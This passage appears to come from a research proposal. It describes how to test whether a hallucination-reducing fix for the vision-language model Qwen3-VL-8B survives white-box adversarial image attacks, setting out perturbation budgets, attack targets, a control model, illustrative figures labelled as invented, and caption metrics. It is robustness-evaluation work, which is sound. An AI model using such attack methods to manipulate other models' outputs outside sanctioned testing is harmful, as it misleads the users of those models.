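The most informative experiment would compare one recent model with and without a fix, and attack each version separately. Qwen3-VL-8B is a good candidate because its weights are public and strong white-box attacks on it exist. For the fix, researchers could use the method that Liu and colleagues tested on five recent models. It finds the components that are more active when the model hallucinates and scales down their output:

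h ← s × h, where s is between 0 and 0.75

This reduced object hallucination by up to 76% and cost at most two points of accuracy. It involves no randomness or hard cut-offs, so an attacker can compute gradients through it directly. The experiment would then run as follows:

1. Prepare the original model and the fixed one, with the same prompts, image resolution and greedy decoding. Add a control version that changes only the "yes" score by a constant, chosen so that its yes rate on clean images matches the fixed model's.
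2. For each image and question, optimise a separate attack against each version, at 1/255, 2/255 and 4/255. Push towards "yes" for absent objects and "no" for present ones. Use the same number of steps and restarts for every version. Larger budgets would leave little accuracy to compare.
3. Test every version on the clean images and on all the attacked copies, including those built on the other versions.
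4. Report accuracy, the drop under attack, the yes rate, and the numbers of missed and invented objects.

Invented figures for the two main versions show why the separate attacks matter:

| Version | Clean | Attack built on the original | Attack built on the fixed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 86% | 30% | 55% |
| Fixed | 90% | 52% | 31% |

Testing with only the attack made for the original model would suggest that the fix raised accuracy under attack by 22 points. When each version is tested with an attack made for it, the gain is one point, and the drop in accuracy caused by the attack grows from 56 points to 59. The control version would show whether even that one point comes from a shift towards answering "yes" or "no".

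The test also needs enough questions. Assuming the four accuracy scores are independent, the difference between the two accuracy drops would have a standard error of roughly 1.5 points with 3,000 questions. With 300, as in each split of the ORCA tests, the standard error would be about five points, which is too large for the test to detect most plausible effects.

Captions need their own measures, because an attack can hide an object without causing any hallucination. Guesmi and Shafique (2026), in *Do Not Leave a Gap*, designed an attack that does this by making the object's features resemble the background. They measure two things that would be useful here:

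preservation = objects in both captions ÷ objects in the clean caption

grounded hallucination = new objects that a detector can't find ÷ objects in the attacked caption

Suppose the clean caption mentions a table, cup, knife, lamp and chair, and the attacked one mentions the table, cup, chair and a bowl that isn't there. Preservation is 60% (three of five objects) and grounded hallucination is 25% (one of four). Guesmi and Shafique run the detector on the attacked image, which could fool the detector too. Human labels of the original image would be safer, and could also be used to measure object coverage directly.

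The questions should cover attributes and relations as well as objects. *Mirage in the Eyes* (Wang et al.) had people classify the errors and found that open models more often invented content under attack, while commercial models more often got attributes or relations wrong. POPE would miss most of the attribute and relation errors. Repeating the experiment on InternVL3-8B, which has a different encoder, would show whether the result depends on Qwen3-VL's design.
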